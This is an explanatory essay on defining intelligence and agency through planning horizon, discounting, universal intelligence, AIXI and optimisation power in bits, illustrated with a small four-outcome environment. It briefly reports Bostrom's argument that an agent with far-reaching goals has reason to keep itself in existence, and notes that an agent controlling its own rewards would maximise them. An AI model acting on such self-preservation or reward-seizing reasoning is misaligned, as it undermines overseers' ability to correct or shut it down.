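# How intelligence and agency are defined by planning horizon and control over the future

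## What does it mean to define intelligence or agency by planning ahead and controlling the future?

By many definitions, a system is more intelligent, or more of an agent, the further ahead it plans or the more reliably it brings about particular outcomes. These definitions come from artificial intelligence, psychology, biology and philosophy, and range from single phrases to equations.

*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) places a thermostat, a chess engine and a human being on one scale of agency and asks what increases along it. A thermostat reacts to the present temperature and affects one room. A chess engine looks many moves ahead, but nothing beyond the board depends on it. A person who saves for retirement gives up money now for a life forty years away, and much of that life depends on the decision. How far ahead the system looks and how much of the future depends on it both seem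 to increase. Because they rise together in familiar examples, they are easy to mistake for one quantity.

Some informal definitions of intelligence require only skill at planning, while others also count success. The psychologist J. P. Das described intelligence as "the ability to plan and structure one's behavior with an end in view", one of some seventy definitions that Legg and Hutter gathered in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007). This definition covers only planning, so someone whose careful plans all fail still qualifies. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly takes intelligence to be "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", and adds that this skill can serve more or less any goal. The computer scientist John McCarthy, also in the collection, defines intelligence as "the computational part of the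 ability to achieve goals in the world". His definition includes success, though presumably only the part that comes from thinking rather than from strength or money.

The word "planning" occurs in only three entries in that collection, none of them from an AI researcher, while half of the eighteen definitions from AI researchers mention goals. For most of these researchers, planning matters only as a way to reach goals, and a system that reached them some other way would meet their definitions equally well.

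Researchers disagree about whether a thermostat has any agency. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) notes that some approaches in AI count thermostats as agents, but defends a narrower concept that requires deliberation with a model of the world. The biologist Michael Levin takes the other side in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, arguing that familiar goals must have evolved from primitive versions, and that the most likely candidates for these are simple circuits that hold some quantity steady.

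### The loop between agent and environment

Most of the formal definitions use a model of an agent interacting with an environment, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto describe in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards). At each step the agent receives an observation and chooses an action, and the environment responds by moving to a new state and returning a new observation. The state is everything about the situation so far that affects what happens next. The agent sees the whole state in a simple game, but only part of it in most real situations. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action based on what it has seen so far.

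In Sutton and Barto's scheme, the environment includes everything the agent cannot change at will, even a robot's motors or a person's muscles. An agent can understand its environment perfectly and still be unable to control it, just as someone can know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and be unable to solve one. The agent therefore controls the future only indirectly, by choosing actions whose results the environment determines.

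To plan, an agent needs a world model, meaning information from which it can predict the effects of its actions on the environment. Levine gives the example of a heating thermostat, which lacks one. If somebody rewires the thermostat so that its signal switches on a cooling unit, it will run the unit whenever the room gets colder, making the room colder still. The thermostat cannot adjust because it has no record of which device does what.

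But prediction alone gives no reason to act. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, point out that a pure predictor does not rank states as better or worse, and that motivation requires knowledge of both the current state and a desired future one. A reward or a utility function can supply the ranking. A reward is a number that the environment sends the agent at each step. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, or to a whole course of events, and the agent picks the policy with the highest expected utility. Levine restates a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern that if an agent can compare any two gambles, has no circular preferences, and meets two further consistency conditions, it behaves as if it were maximising the expectation of some utility function. The theorem does not fix that function's scale or zero point.

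Future rewards usually count for less than present ones. The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the value of a reward for each step of delay. An agent facing the rewards R₁, R₂, R₃ and so on judges them by the sum

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

An agent with a discount factor γ of 0 considers only the next reward, and Sutton and Barto call such an agent "myopic". As γ approaches 1, the agent becomes more farsighted.

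### The four-outcome world

A very small environment can show how the definitions differ. The agent begins in a state called "start", where it can go left to A or right to "hub". From hub it can go to B, C or D. Once it reaches A, B, C or D, it stays there permanently. The reward is 0.3 for arriving at A, 1 for arriving at B, and 0 for everything else.

An agent can go left to A for an immediate reward of 0.3, or go right for no immediate reward and reach B one step later for a reward of 1. If it looks one step ahead, it compares 0.3 with 0 and goes left. If it looks two steps ahead, it compares 0.3 with 1 and goes right. If it also discounts rewards by a factor of γ for each step of delay, B is worth γ, so it goes right only if γ is above 0.3.

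| Agent | Value it finds on the left | Value it finds on the right | Where it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead, any γ | 0.3 | 0 | A |
| Looks two steps ahead, γ = 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | A |
| Looks two steps ahead, γ = 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 | B |
| Looks two steps ahead, no discounting | 0.3 | 1 | B |

The agents in the top two rows both move to A, but one never considers B, while the other considers it and decides it isn't worth the wait. An observer who saw only the move could not tell short sight from impatience, and a definition based only on behaviour would not distinguish them. Behaviour in this world also can't distinguish an agent that looks two steps ahead from one that looks two hundred, because the agent can't affect anything that happens after the second step.

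### Four meanings of "horizon"

An agent's planning horizon is how many steps ahead it considers the consequences of its actions. *Planning Horizon*, a section of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's AI textbook, compares a dog with a person. A dog that hears its name runs for a reward a few moments away, but plausibly does nothing for the sake of a reward in several months, whereas people work hard now for a holiday next year. The section classifies agents into those that don't consider the future at all, those that look a fixed number of steps ahead, those that look as far as a goal at an unknown distance, and those that plan to go on forever, such as the module that keeps a legged robot from falling over. That module has a longer planning horizon than a person saving for retirement, which is a reason to doubt that planning horizon alone can measure intelligence.

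Steps are also an awkward unit because, in Sutton and Barto's framework, they need not be fixed intervals of time. An action can be applying a voltage to a motor or deciding to go to graduate school, so "two steps ahead" can mean two milliseconds or several years, depending on how someone describes the problem.

An agent's effective horizon depends on its discount factor, γ. If the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step forever, the discounted sum is 1/(1−γ). With γ = 0.9 that is 10, the same as ten undiscounted rewards, so the effective horizon is about ten steps. With γ = 0.99 it is about a hundred. Rewards lose value gradually with delay, with no sharp cutoff at the horizon. At γ = 0.9, a reward delayed by ten steps keeps about 35% of its value, and one delayed by thirty steps keeps about 4%. In the four-outcome world, the switch from A to B comes at γ = 0.3, an effective horizon of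 roughly 1.4 steps.

An agent's goal horizon is how far in the future the outcomes it cares about lie. It can be much longer than how far ahead the agent has to plan. Suppose an agent in the four-outcome world wants only to be in C at step 100. It has to plan only two moves, because whatever is in C after two steps is still there after a hundred. As a biological example, Levin (2019) observes in *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”* that the cells of a body maintain organs for far longer than any one cell lives, and attributes the long-range goal to the collective.

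Levin's paper makes the goal horizon part of a general scale, which ranks an agent's sophistication by the size of its "cognitive light cone", the boundary in space and time of the events it can measure, model and try to affect. A tick's cone is tiny. A dog's includes a fair amount of memory but not next month or the next town, and a human's extends decades ahead and sometimes across the planet. Bostrom, by contrast, defines intelligence separately from what an agent cares about. He borrows from the philosopher Derek Parfit the example of a hedonist who cares about all future pleasures and pains except those that fall on a Tuesday, and holds that such an agent could still be highly intelligent because it could reason impeccably from means to ends. By this definition, a superb planner who cared about nothing after this evening would be no less intelligent, though it would rank lower on Levin's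 scale. The two accounts disagree about whether caring about distant things is part of the capacity itself or only one way an agent might use it.

How far ahead an agent's goals extend has practical consequences. Bostrom argues that an agent whose final goal extends some way into the future usually has a reason to remain in existence, even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake, because it can then help achieve the goal.

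Finally, an AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. Levine puts the figure for software tasks at about sixteen hours as of May 2026, up from seconds in 2019. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of AI agents built on language models, distinguishes this measure from the horizon of a task, which is the number of successive decisions or actions the task requires. For example, reaching B takes two actions, whoever attempts it. A system can also complete a long task without looking far ahead. The fixed rule "from start go right, from hub go to B" succeeds every time without foresight, though whoever wrote it may have needed some.

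### Control that an agent exercises and control that it merely has

"Control over the future" is similarly ambiguous. It can mean reliably bringing about a particular outcome or being able to bring about many different ones. The chess program Stockfish has the first kind of control. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe how it checkmates its human opponent in game after game, whatever the opponent tries. A person with a large sum in the bank and no plans for it has the second kind, because they could bring about many different futures but have not yet brought about any of them.

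In the four-outcome world, an agent at start can reach four final states. At hub it can reach three, and at A, B, C or D only the one it is in. Exercising control therefore leaves the agent with fewer outcomes to choose from. An agent that reaches B gets the highest possible reward, but it has no more choice left than an agent that accepted a lower reward at A.

Joseph Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, finds the same split among existing definitions. Some, such as the ability to solve complex problems, apply to anyone who has the ability, even if they never use it. Others, such as adaptation to the environment, depend only on the final result, so an agent that reached B by tossing coins would fully meet them. Chen combines the two kinds by requiring that an intelligent agent predict the future accurately and that its benefit come from the prediction, which excludes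 an agent that reached B by chance.

A definition based on available control also depends on whether it counts every action the environment permits or only those the agent perceives as open to it. Chen gives weight to perceived actions, and compares a student who finds ten solutions to a problem with one who finds one or two. In some sense, both students had the same solutions available, so a measure would distinguish them only if it counted the solutions each had thought of.

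Researchers often measure both exercised and available control in bits. MIT's *Information Theory* traces the word, short for "binary digits", to Claude Shannon's 1948 paper "A Mathematical Theory of Communication". An outcome with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so halving the probability adds one bit, and singling out one of four equally likely outcomes takes two. Optimisation power measures exercised control by counting, in bits, how improbable an outcome at least that good would have been by default. Empowerment measures available control as the most information that an agent's actions could carry into its later observations or states.

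### Whose goals, compared with what, and by when

A definition based on steering the future has to specify whose goals count. Prediction does not raise this question in the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that a forecaster can be scored by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, and that two good forecasters with the same information will tend to agree. But two equally skilled generals on opposite sides of a war will steer towards different results. If Alice likes pepperoni pizza and Bob likes pineapple, a pineapple pizza is a failure for Alice and a success for Bob. Similarly, an agent in the four-outcome world that wants D and goes straight there has steered perfectly but earned a reward of 0. Scoring each agent by its own utility function does not solve the problem, because the scale of a utility function is arbitrary, so an agent that assigns 10 to its favourite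 outcome has not achieved more by reaching it than one that assigns 1.

The comparison also needs a default, which is what would have happened without steering. If the agent does nothing and stays at start, B never happens. If it tosses a fair coin between left and right and then picks at random among B, C and D, it reaches B one time in six. If we treat the four outcomes as equally likely, the chance of B is one in four. How much of an achievement it is to reach B depends on which default we use, and the environment alone does not determine which is right.

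The span of time matters just as much. After one step, the agent that went left has 0.3 and the agent that went right has nothing, but after two steps the agent that went right is ahead with 1. Likewise, someone who saves for retirement is poorer at forty than a neighbour with the same salary who has spent everything on the house.

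## Why did Legg and Hutter remove the planning horizon from their definition of intelligence?

Legg and Hutter (2007) left the planning horizon out of their definition in *Universal Intelligence* because they wanted a single formula that could score any agent, from a fly to a computer program. With a fixed horizon, every score would have depended on a number they had to choose, and for any horizon there is some task that needs a longer one.

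Legg and Hutter began with psychologists' definitions of intelligence and condensed what these had in common into an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The phrase doesn't mention planning, which they regard as one of several capacities that lead to success.

Legg and Hutter already had difficulty with time when they were defining intelligence informally. Whether a child is as intelligent as an adult depends on how long we allow for learning. An agent that solves a hard problem immediately may only be experienced, and an agent with unlimited time can try solutions blindly until one works. They concluded that intelligence is the ability to learn and adapt as quickly as the problem allows.

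### From the phrase to the formula

They call their measure universal intelligence and write it as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent's policy and μ is an environment. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in that environment. The sum covers every environment that a computer program could simulate, including those that involve chance, as long as the total reward stays within a limit explained below. The formula has no separate term for the goal, because each environment determines what earns a reward. Similarly, a trainer can't explain a task to a dog but can reward it for doing the right thing.

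K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed computer, called the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, whereas a record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit, so an environment with a 30-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 40-bit program.

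Some weighting is unavoidable, since infinitely many environments cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Almost everyone continues 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, for example, although a fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Legg and Hutter want agents to benefit on average from reasoning this way, even if it sometimes fails. In one of their examples, a stranger points to twenty $10 notes in turn and hands over each one if you say "yes". After twelve notes, "yes" is plainly the intelligent answer, even if the stranger secretly intends to shoot you for saying it a thirteenth time and someone not intelligent enough to see the pattern might survive by luck.

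The four-outcome world is one of the environments, because no path through it earns more than 1. An agent that looks one step ahead earns 0.3 there, and one that looks two steps ahead without discounting earns 1. An agent that picks at random averages about 0.32, slightly more than the one-step agent. If the shortest program for this world were 20 bits long, looking the extra step would add 0.7 × 2^(−20) to an agent's universal intelligence, which is less than a millionth. A high score therefore requires success in very many environments. By this measure, the chess computer Deep Blue ranks below a very simple program that records which actions have earned rewards and usually repeats the best one, because Deep Blue can only play chess.

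AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest possible score. At each step it considers every computable environment consistent with what it has seen, weights each by its simplicity, works through all the possible futures, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can compute K in general. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still uses the score to describe a continuum from human-level AI through superintelligence to AIXI.

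### Two agents and three ways to weigh the future

The horizon is a problem because the term V(π, μ) adds up rewards over time, so which of two agents is more intelligent can depend on how much later rewards count. Legg and Hutter compare a quick agent, which soon finds a way to earn 0.9 in every cycle (one round of action and response), with an exploring agent, which averages 0.2 for 80 cycles and then earns 1.0 in every cycle. After 100 cycles the quick agent has 90 and the exploring agent has 36. The exploring agent catches up at cycle 640, and after 1,000 cycles it leads by 936 to 900.

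The standard solution is to discount future rewards. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, for example, the effective horizon is about 20 cycles. The table shows each agent's discount-weighted average reward per cycle, assuming the exploring agent earns exactly 0.2 in each of its first 80 cycles.

| γ | Effective horizon (cycles) | Quick agent | Exploring agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.90 | 0.21 |
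| 0.99 | 100 | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

The agents' ranking reverses at an effective horizon of about 600 cycles, so under discounting, the choice of γ determines which agent is more intelligent. No single value of γ is high enough for every task. A horizon of 5 is sufficient for tic-tac-toe but not for chess, and some other task will always need a longer horizon than chess does.

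Legg and Hutter's second attempt was to multiply the reward in cycle i by 1/i² instead of γ^i. These weights shrink by a smaller proportion each cycle, so the horizon lengthens as the agent ages. At cycle 100, about half of the remaining weight falls in the next 100 cycles, and at cycle 1,000 about half falls in the next 1,000. They find this appealing because people seldom plan further ahead than about the number of years they have lived. It also leaves no parameter to choose. However, it still favors early reward. The first cycle alone carries about 61% of the total weight, and the exploring agent scores 0.21 while the other agent scores 0.90.

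Legg and Hutter adopted a third solution, which they considered simpler and more general. They dropped discounting and admitted only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, called reward-summable environments. The rewards can then be added up directly, so the formula contains neither γ nor a horizon.

### Where the time preference went

Under this rule, the rewards in the example must shrink or stop, since two rewards of 0.9 already exceed the limit. If one environment divides every reward by 100 and ends after 100 cycles, the quick agent wins by 0.90 to 0.36. If another divides every reward by 1,000 and ends after 1,000 cycles, the exploring agent wins by 0.936 to 0.90. The sum includes both environments, so their weights affect which agent has the higher universal intelligence.

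So the preference between early and late rewards is now part of each environment. Legg and Hutter acknowledge this, writing that the rewards have "the temporal preference already factored in". In response to the objection that nothing in the real world keeps total reward below 1, they suggest that an environment could use geometric or harmonic discounting, the two methods they had removed from the formula, to stay within the limit.

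Each reward-summable environment has its own horizon, a point after which almost no reward is left to earn. Total reward is at most 1, so an environment can give a reward of 0.1 at most ten times. The environments share no common horizon because this point can be arbitrarily late. For any number N, there is an environment that gives nothing until cycle N and then gives 1. But its program has to specify N, which takes about twenty bits or more for most numbers near a million, and this cuts the environment's weight by a factor of about a million. A round number such as a billion has a shorter description, so it reduces the weight less. Most long delays therefore have very little effect on the intelligence score, even though nobody chose a discount factor.

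Agents that plan still score higher in environments where planning helps, such as the four-outcome world. Legg and Hutter give a similar example, in which an agent must climb a playground slide for no reward before it can slide down for a large reward.

Counting total reward partly answers Chen's objection that defining intelligence by reward overvalues greedy agents. In the Stanford marshmallow experiment, children who waited received more marshmallows, and people usually consider waiting the more intelligent choice. Comparing rewards step by step would favour the child who eats immediately, but universal intelligence counts the total, so it favours the child who waits. Chen adds that the total can't show whether the child foresaw the result or was merely lucky. Summing over many environments makes luck a less likely explanation, though it doesn't prove foresight.

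Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, argues that any choice about discounting is arbitrary and has no known connection with intelligence, so a definition should leave it open. His scheme treats environments as voters deciding which of two agents is more intelligent, and each votes for the agent that earned more reward in it. A mathematical object called an ultrafilter specifies which groups of environments are large enough to win. Choosing an ultrafilter settles every decision about time, along with others such as how much risk is acceptable. The drawback is that nobody can write down a concrete example of the kind of ultrafilter he needs, although mathematicians have proved that such ultrafilters exist.

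### How much depends on the reference machine

The length of the shortest program depends on the computer that runs it. This makes little difference when measuring complexity, because one universal machine can simulate another using a translation program of fixed length, so the two measurements differ by at most a constant. But universal intelligence weights each environment exponentially by its complexity, so a difference of 20 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

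Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that the choice of reference machine can reduce AIXI's score to almost 0. They take the action AIXI would choose first and construct an environment that gives a reward of 0 forever after that action and 1 forever after any other. They then choose a reference machine on which this environment has so short a program that it receives nearly all the weight. Any agent that starts with a different action scores almost 1 on that machine.

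AIXI also uses a reference machine to form its own expectations, and a bad one can disable it. Suppose AIXI begins nearly certain that any departure from some fixed policy will lead to zero reward forever. As long as the policy earns a little, AIXI never departs from it and never discovers the mistake. In a task that rewards it for predicting the next bit of a sequence, it could keep getting only a third of the bits right, which is worse than guessing at random. If it cared only about the next reward, it would predict well because the imagined punishment would come too late to matter, so a longer horizon makes it perform worse in this case. A similar choice of reference machine can bring the policy of doing nothing as close as we like to the highest possible score.

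Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure, which Hutter helped to devise, is "entirely subjective". Legg and Hutter had conceded that changing the machine could change how agents rank, but they expected little effect on highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory account of what makes a machine natural. We could require short translation programs to and from some standard machine, but then which machines counted as natural would depend on the standard. Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they imitate one another and found that the procedure never settles on a stable answer. These results rule out any guarantee that holds for every machine, but they don't show that the machines people would actually choose give absurd scores.

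The preference for simplicity is also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the definition. Alexander points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100 bits. An agent could do very well in nearly every environment and still score poorly if the few in which it did badly were simple.

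### Estimating the score

No program can compute K, so nobody can calculate an agent's universal intelligence exactly. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition is different from a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularity, but in practice they test for only a limited number of regularities. If they defined randomness as passing those tests, someone could construct a patterned sequence that counted as random.

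Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, built such a test. They generated random programs in a slightly extended version of BF, a programming language with eight symbols, and used each program as an environment. Random generation produces short programs more often than long ones, so short programs automatically get more weight. They discarded programs that ran for too long, and reversed the sign of the rewards half the time so that an agent acting at random would average zero.

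"An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure" (Legg and Veness, 2011) drops Legg and Hutter's rule that total reward never exceeds 1, because there is no way to know whether an arbitrary program will obey it. The paper does not use discounting either, since that would give the least weight to the late cycles, when an agent has learned the most. Instead, it adds up undiscounted rewards over trials of a fixed length, so someone has to choose a time span, which Legg and Hutter's definition had avoided.

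The length of the trials affected which agent the test ranked as most intelligent, as in the example of the quick agent and the exploring agent. In trials of 100,000 cycles, the agents ranked in the order the researchers expected. An agent that only tracks the average reward of each action scored lowest, followed by several standard learning algorithms, and MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI, scored highest. In shorter trials, every agent scored lower and MC-AIXI lost its lead, but the order of the others stayed the same. MC-AIXI seems to learn slowly because its world model is complex. Attempts to make it also do well in short trials failed.

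Changing the number of symbols on the reference machine's tape, or the order in which it delivered observations and rewards, made no qualitative difference to the test results. This is somewhat reassuring, but these were small variations on a single machine, and Legg and Veness say that others need testing. Their sample also suggests that programs that count as simple need not be trivial. Almost 40% of the programs had ten symbols or fewer, but the researchers who inspected them could not understand many of those with only about thirty.

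### The cost of thinking

Universal intelligence doesn't depend on how much computation an agent does. Leike and Hutter prove that a table listing AIXI's actions for a long enough initial period would score almost as well as AIXI, although the table does no planning. Legg and Hutter accept such cases. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the human merely because its brain was smaller. They consider computational efficiency valuable but not part of what intelligence means. Their measure favours agents that learn from little data, however, because slow learners miss rewards.

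Orseau and Ring object in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* that an agent built to maximise this score would compute forever and never act. They first combine the measure with Stuart Russell's idea of bounded optimality, where the goal is to find the best program that a given machine can run. The agent gets a fixed number of computing steps per cycle and a fixed amount of memory for its program and data. If it doesn't choose an action in time, a default action takes effect.

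Even in this version, the agent's computer is outside the world. In their final definition, the environment runs the agent's program and can alter or destroy it, so there is no separate limit on computing time, only on the length of the initial program. They illustrate this with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules. The agent is a patch of cells containing a pattern called its "heart", and it scores a point for every step that the heart survives. Moving patterns from elsewhere on the grid can hit the agent while it is still working out what to do, so taking longer to think puts it at greater risk.

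In both of their definitions, Orseau and Ring multiply the value of each step by a "horizon function" whose weights add up to 1. They note that the original measure treats this function as part of the environment. Because they separate it from the environment, someone must again choose how much the future counts.

The embedded definition is more realistic. It identifies the best program to start in a given world, so a program's score depends on its hardware and surroundings as well as on how well it reasons. This is useful to an engineer who has to build something, but less suited to the original purpose of comparing minds that run on different hardware.

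### Agents that want something else

All of these scores treat the reward, or some other measure of value chosen in advance, as the agent's goal. In the four-outcome world, the impatient agent therefore scores no higher than the short-sighted one, and the agent that wants D scores 0 even though it gets D. Chen raises the same problem for comparisons between people and machines. A child who dislikes marshmallows has no reason to wait for a second one. A person playing a puzzle game may give up points to have more fun, while a program probably pursues only the score.

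Legg and Hutter argue that if an agent had no goal, or no wish to pursue it, its intelligence would be unobservable and of no practical consequence. This is a reasonable answer for an agent that does nothing, but it doesn't cover the agent that goes to D, whose skill anyone can see once they know its goal. Legg and Hutter also warn that an agent with complete control over its own rewards could always give itself the maximum, so the rewards have to come from outside the agent.

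The problem is clearest for an agent that tries to earn as little reward as possible. Leike and Hutter observe that getting the lowest possible score is as hard as getting the highest, because reversing all the rewards turns one task into the other. The agent at the bottom of the scale is therefore as capable as AIXI. *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (2021) extends the measure to environments that can punish as well as reward, and considers using the absolute value of the score, which would put this agent at the top. But it also proves that, on suitably symmetric reference machines, every agent that ignores reward scores exactly 0. Taking the absolute value leaves that score at 0, however skilfully the agent pursues its own aims, which is one reason to look at measures that need no fixed goal, such as empowerment and POWER.

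## Can the steering of the future be measured in bits?

Steering can be measured in bits, but the number depends on what the agent wants and on what would have happened without it, and someone has to specify both. Yudkowsky proposed such a measure, optimisation power, in two 2008 blog posts, *Optimization* and *Measuring Optimization Power*. Universal intelligence gave a score of 0 to the agent that wants D and goes there. Optimisation power uses each agent's own preferences, so that agent scores as high as one that wants B and gets it.

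To calculate it, list the possible outcomes in the agent's order of preference and find the one that happened. Then add up the default probabilities of that outcome and of every other outcome the agent likes at least as much. The smaller the total, the smaller the target the agent hit. Optimisation power converts the total to bits:

OP(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x)

Here P is the default distribution, the probabilities of outcomes if the agent did not act or acted at random. Getting the second best of eight equally likely outcomes is worth 2 bits, because two outcomes in eight are at least that good. Yudkowsky uses a logarithm because most targets that interest us are extremely small. A Toyota Corolla contains roughly 10²⁹ atoms, and almost none of their possible arrangements would be a vehicle, let alone one as good as a Corolla. On a logarithmic scale, a one-in-a-million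 target is only about 20 bits.

In the four-outcome world, reaching the best outcome is worth 2 bits if we count all four as equally likely. If the default is instead an agent acting at random, A has a probability of 1/2 and B, C and D have 1/6 each. Reaching B when B is best is then worth log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits. Turning right at the start contributes 1 of these bits, and picking B from the three outcomes at the hub contributes the other 1.58. Reaching A when A is best is worth only 1 bit, because the random agent would get there half the time.

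| What the agent prefers | Where it ends | Bits, equal outcomes | Bits, random actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, then A, then C or D | B | 2 | 2.58 |
| B, then A, then C or D | A | 1 | 0.58 |
| A above all | A | 2 | 1 |
| D above all | D | 2 | 2.58 |

The short-sighted agent and the impatient agent from the first section both go to A, but they get different scores. If the short-sighted agent would have preferred B, A is its second choice and scores 0.58 bits against random actions. The impatient agent discounts B so heavily that A is its first choice, so it scores 1 bit. We can assign these scores only if we already know what each agent prefers.

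The formula doesn't include planning, so the fixed rule "from start go right, from hub go to B" scores 2.58 bits, the same as an agent that worked out the route. But the score does depend on when we measure it. If we rank states by the reward earned so far, the agent at A has 1 bit after one step and the agent at hub has 0. After two steps, they have 0.58 and 2.58 bits.

An agent that tosses coins and reaches B by luck also gets 2.58 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) accounts for luck by averaging an action's score over all the outcomes it might have produced. The coin-tossing agent, if it prefers B and then A, averages 0.72 bits. This is more than the 0.58 bits of an agent with the same preferences that always goes to A. Only an agent certain to get the worst outcome scores 0, so an agent that does no better than the default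 still scores above 0.

### From optimisation power to intelligence

The economist Robin Hanson objected, in a comment on *Measuring Optimization Power*, that wealth and power also allow people to achieve improbable goals. Someone who inherits a fortune and buys the castle they want scores many bits under the formula. Yudkowsky replied that he did not equate intelligence with a number of bits in some arbitrary domain. He defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which requires optimisation power to be efficient and to work across domains.

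"Cross-domain" means that the agent can steer in many kinds of situation, including unfamiliar ones. Bees can't build dams and beavers can't build hives, but a human who has watched both could build a dam with a honeycomb structure. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess but could not have stopped him from kicking the computer off the table. This condition resembles Legg and Hutter's "wide range of environments", although Yudkowsky gives no formula for combining scores from different domains.

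"Efficient" means that the agent uses few resources. In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky suggests dividing optimisation power by the resources used. Evolution has produced butterflies, which no engineer can yet build, but it needed a global ecosystem and an enormous amount of time. He therefore considers it stupid by human standards. One reader of the post pointed out that if we ignore the number of attempts, the best algorithm is usually exhaustive search. *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), also by Yudkowsky, quotes a definition by the inventor Ray Kurzweil that likewise includes the optimal use of limited resources, including time. Legg and Hutter left efficiency out of their definition.

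Dividing by resources is difficult because the ranking of agents can depend on the baseline and on which resource is counted. Suppose the only resource in the four-outcome world is moves. If we weight outcomes by how often random actions produce them, an agent that wants B and reaches it gets 1.29 bits per move, and an agent that wants A and reaches it gets 1. If we count the outcomes equally instead, the first agent gets 1 bit per move and the second gets 2, so the order reverses. Real agents also use several resources at once, and a ranking by bits per dollar may differ from a ranking by bits per second.

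Hanson thought that simple division made little sense for this reason. He preferred what economists call a production function, which describes how output changes when one input varies and the others stay fixed. Psychologists similarly study how performance varies with IQ under standard conditions. Yudkowsky replied that output is hard to measure when it is a hypothesis or a new drug, and that a creative agent often finds a way around the usual inputs. Both criticisms seem right, but neither provides a usable unit of measurement.

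A better choice of default can partly answer Hanson's original objection. An agent that starts at the hub has a one-in-three chance of reaching B by moving at random, so getting there counts for only 1.58 bits instead of 2.58. Similarly, we could compare the heir who buys a castle with someone who has the same fortune and spends it at random. The number of bits then depends heavily on how we choose the default.

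### What would have happened otherwise

One participant in the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagines two buttons. One produces the best possible world by your preferences, and the other gives you a taco. Both are equally easy to press, but the first scores far more bits if the default treats every possible state of the world as equally likely. So the score seems to reflect the machinery behind the button more than the person pressing it.

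If by default you would have pressed one of the two buttons at random, choosing the better one is worth 1 bit. This answer is sensible, but it requires knowing which options were easy to reach. The same participant therefore argues that finding the right default is almost the whole problem, because it involves deciding which things are hard to do. Yudkowsky similarly distinguishes optimisation power from how impressive a solution seems to people. Deep Blue's programmers had to write the program only once, so people may count all its wins as one achievement, even though it has to find good moves again in every game.

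*Draft: Introduction to optimization* (Altair, 2023) shows that the default also depends on what the observer knows. In its example, space probes land all over a fog-covered planet, then surprisingly roll towards one another and gather in clusters. This is no longer surprising once we learn that the planet is full of craters. Altair accepts that the amount of optimisation is relative to the expectations we choose to measure against, and that the more we assume we know about a system, the less its results will surprise us.

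*Meaning & Agency* (Demski, 2023) raises a deeper difficulty using one of Yudkowsky's own examples, in which a friend drives you to the airport in a city you don't know. You can't predict any of the turns, but you can predict that you will arrive. To measure the friend's optimisation power, we compare the result with a default, a driver who turns at random at each junction. But because you think the friend knows the way, you expect to reach the airport whichever way the car turns, so you don't believe that random turns would leave you lost. To get the default we want, we have to forget that the friend is a competent driver while keeping all our other beliefs about the city. Demski doubts that there is a general procedure for this which doesn't already identify the agent. If there isn't, we can use optimisation power to check whether something we have picked out is an agent, but not to find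 agents in the first place.

In the discussion of MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel's post, one reply treats the default as what would happen in a controlled experiment without the agent. If a messy room has a 1 in 2,048 chance of becoming tidy without a tidying robot, a robot that tidies it scores 11 bits. Learning exactly how the robot works doesn't reduce the score, because the uncertainty is about the room without the robot. This answers Demski well for things we can remove. But the robot's score rises without limit as we become surer that the room would have stayed messy, even though the robot does the same work. If the default is that nothing changes, the score is infinite, as it is for reaching B in the four-outcome world when the alternative is to stay at start.

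We also have to specify the agent's preferences in advance, because any result would score highly if we decided afterwards that the agent had wanted exactly that. For example, we could claim that a mind intended a random-looking sequence of thirty coin tosses. Yudkowsky answers that we should suppose a mind only if doing so shortens our description of events. Stating what the mind wants and how powerful it is takes some information, and the statement must save more information than that when we predict what happens next. For a coin that always lands heads, "it always lands heads" is enough to predict every toss, so supposing that the coin wants to land heads would add nothing.

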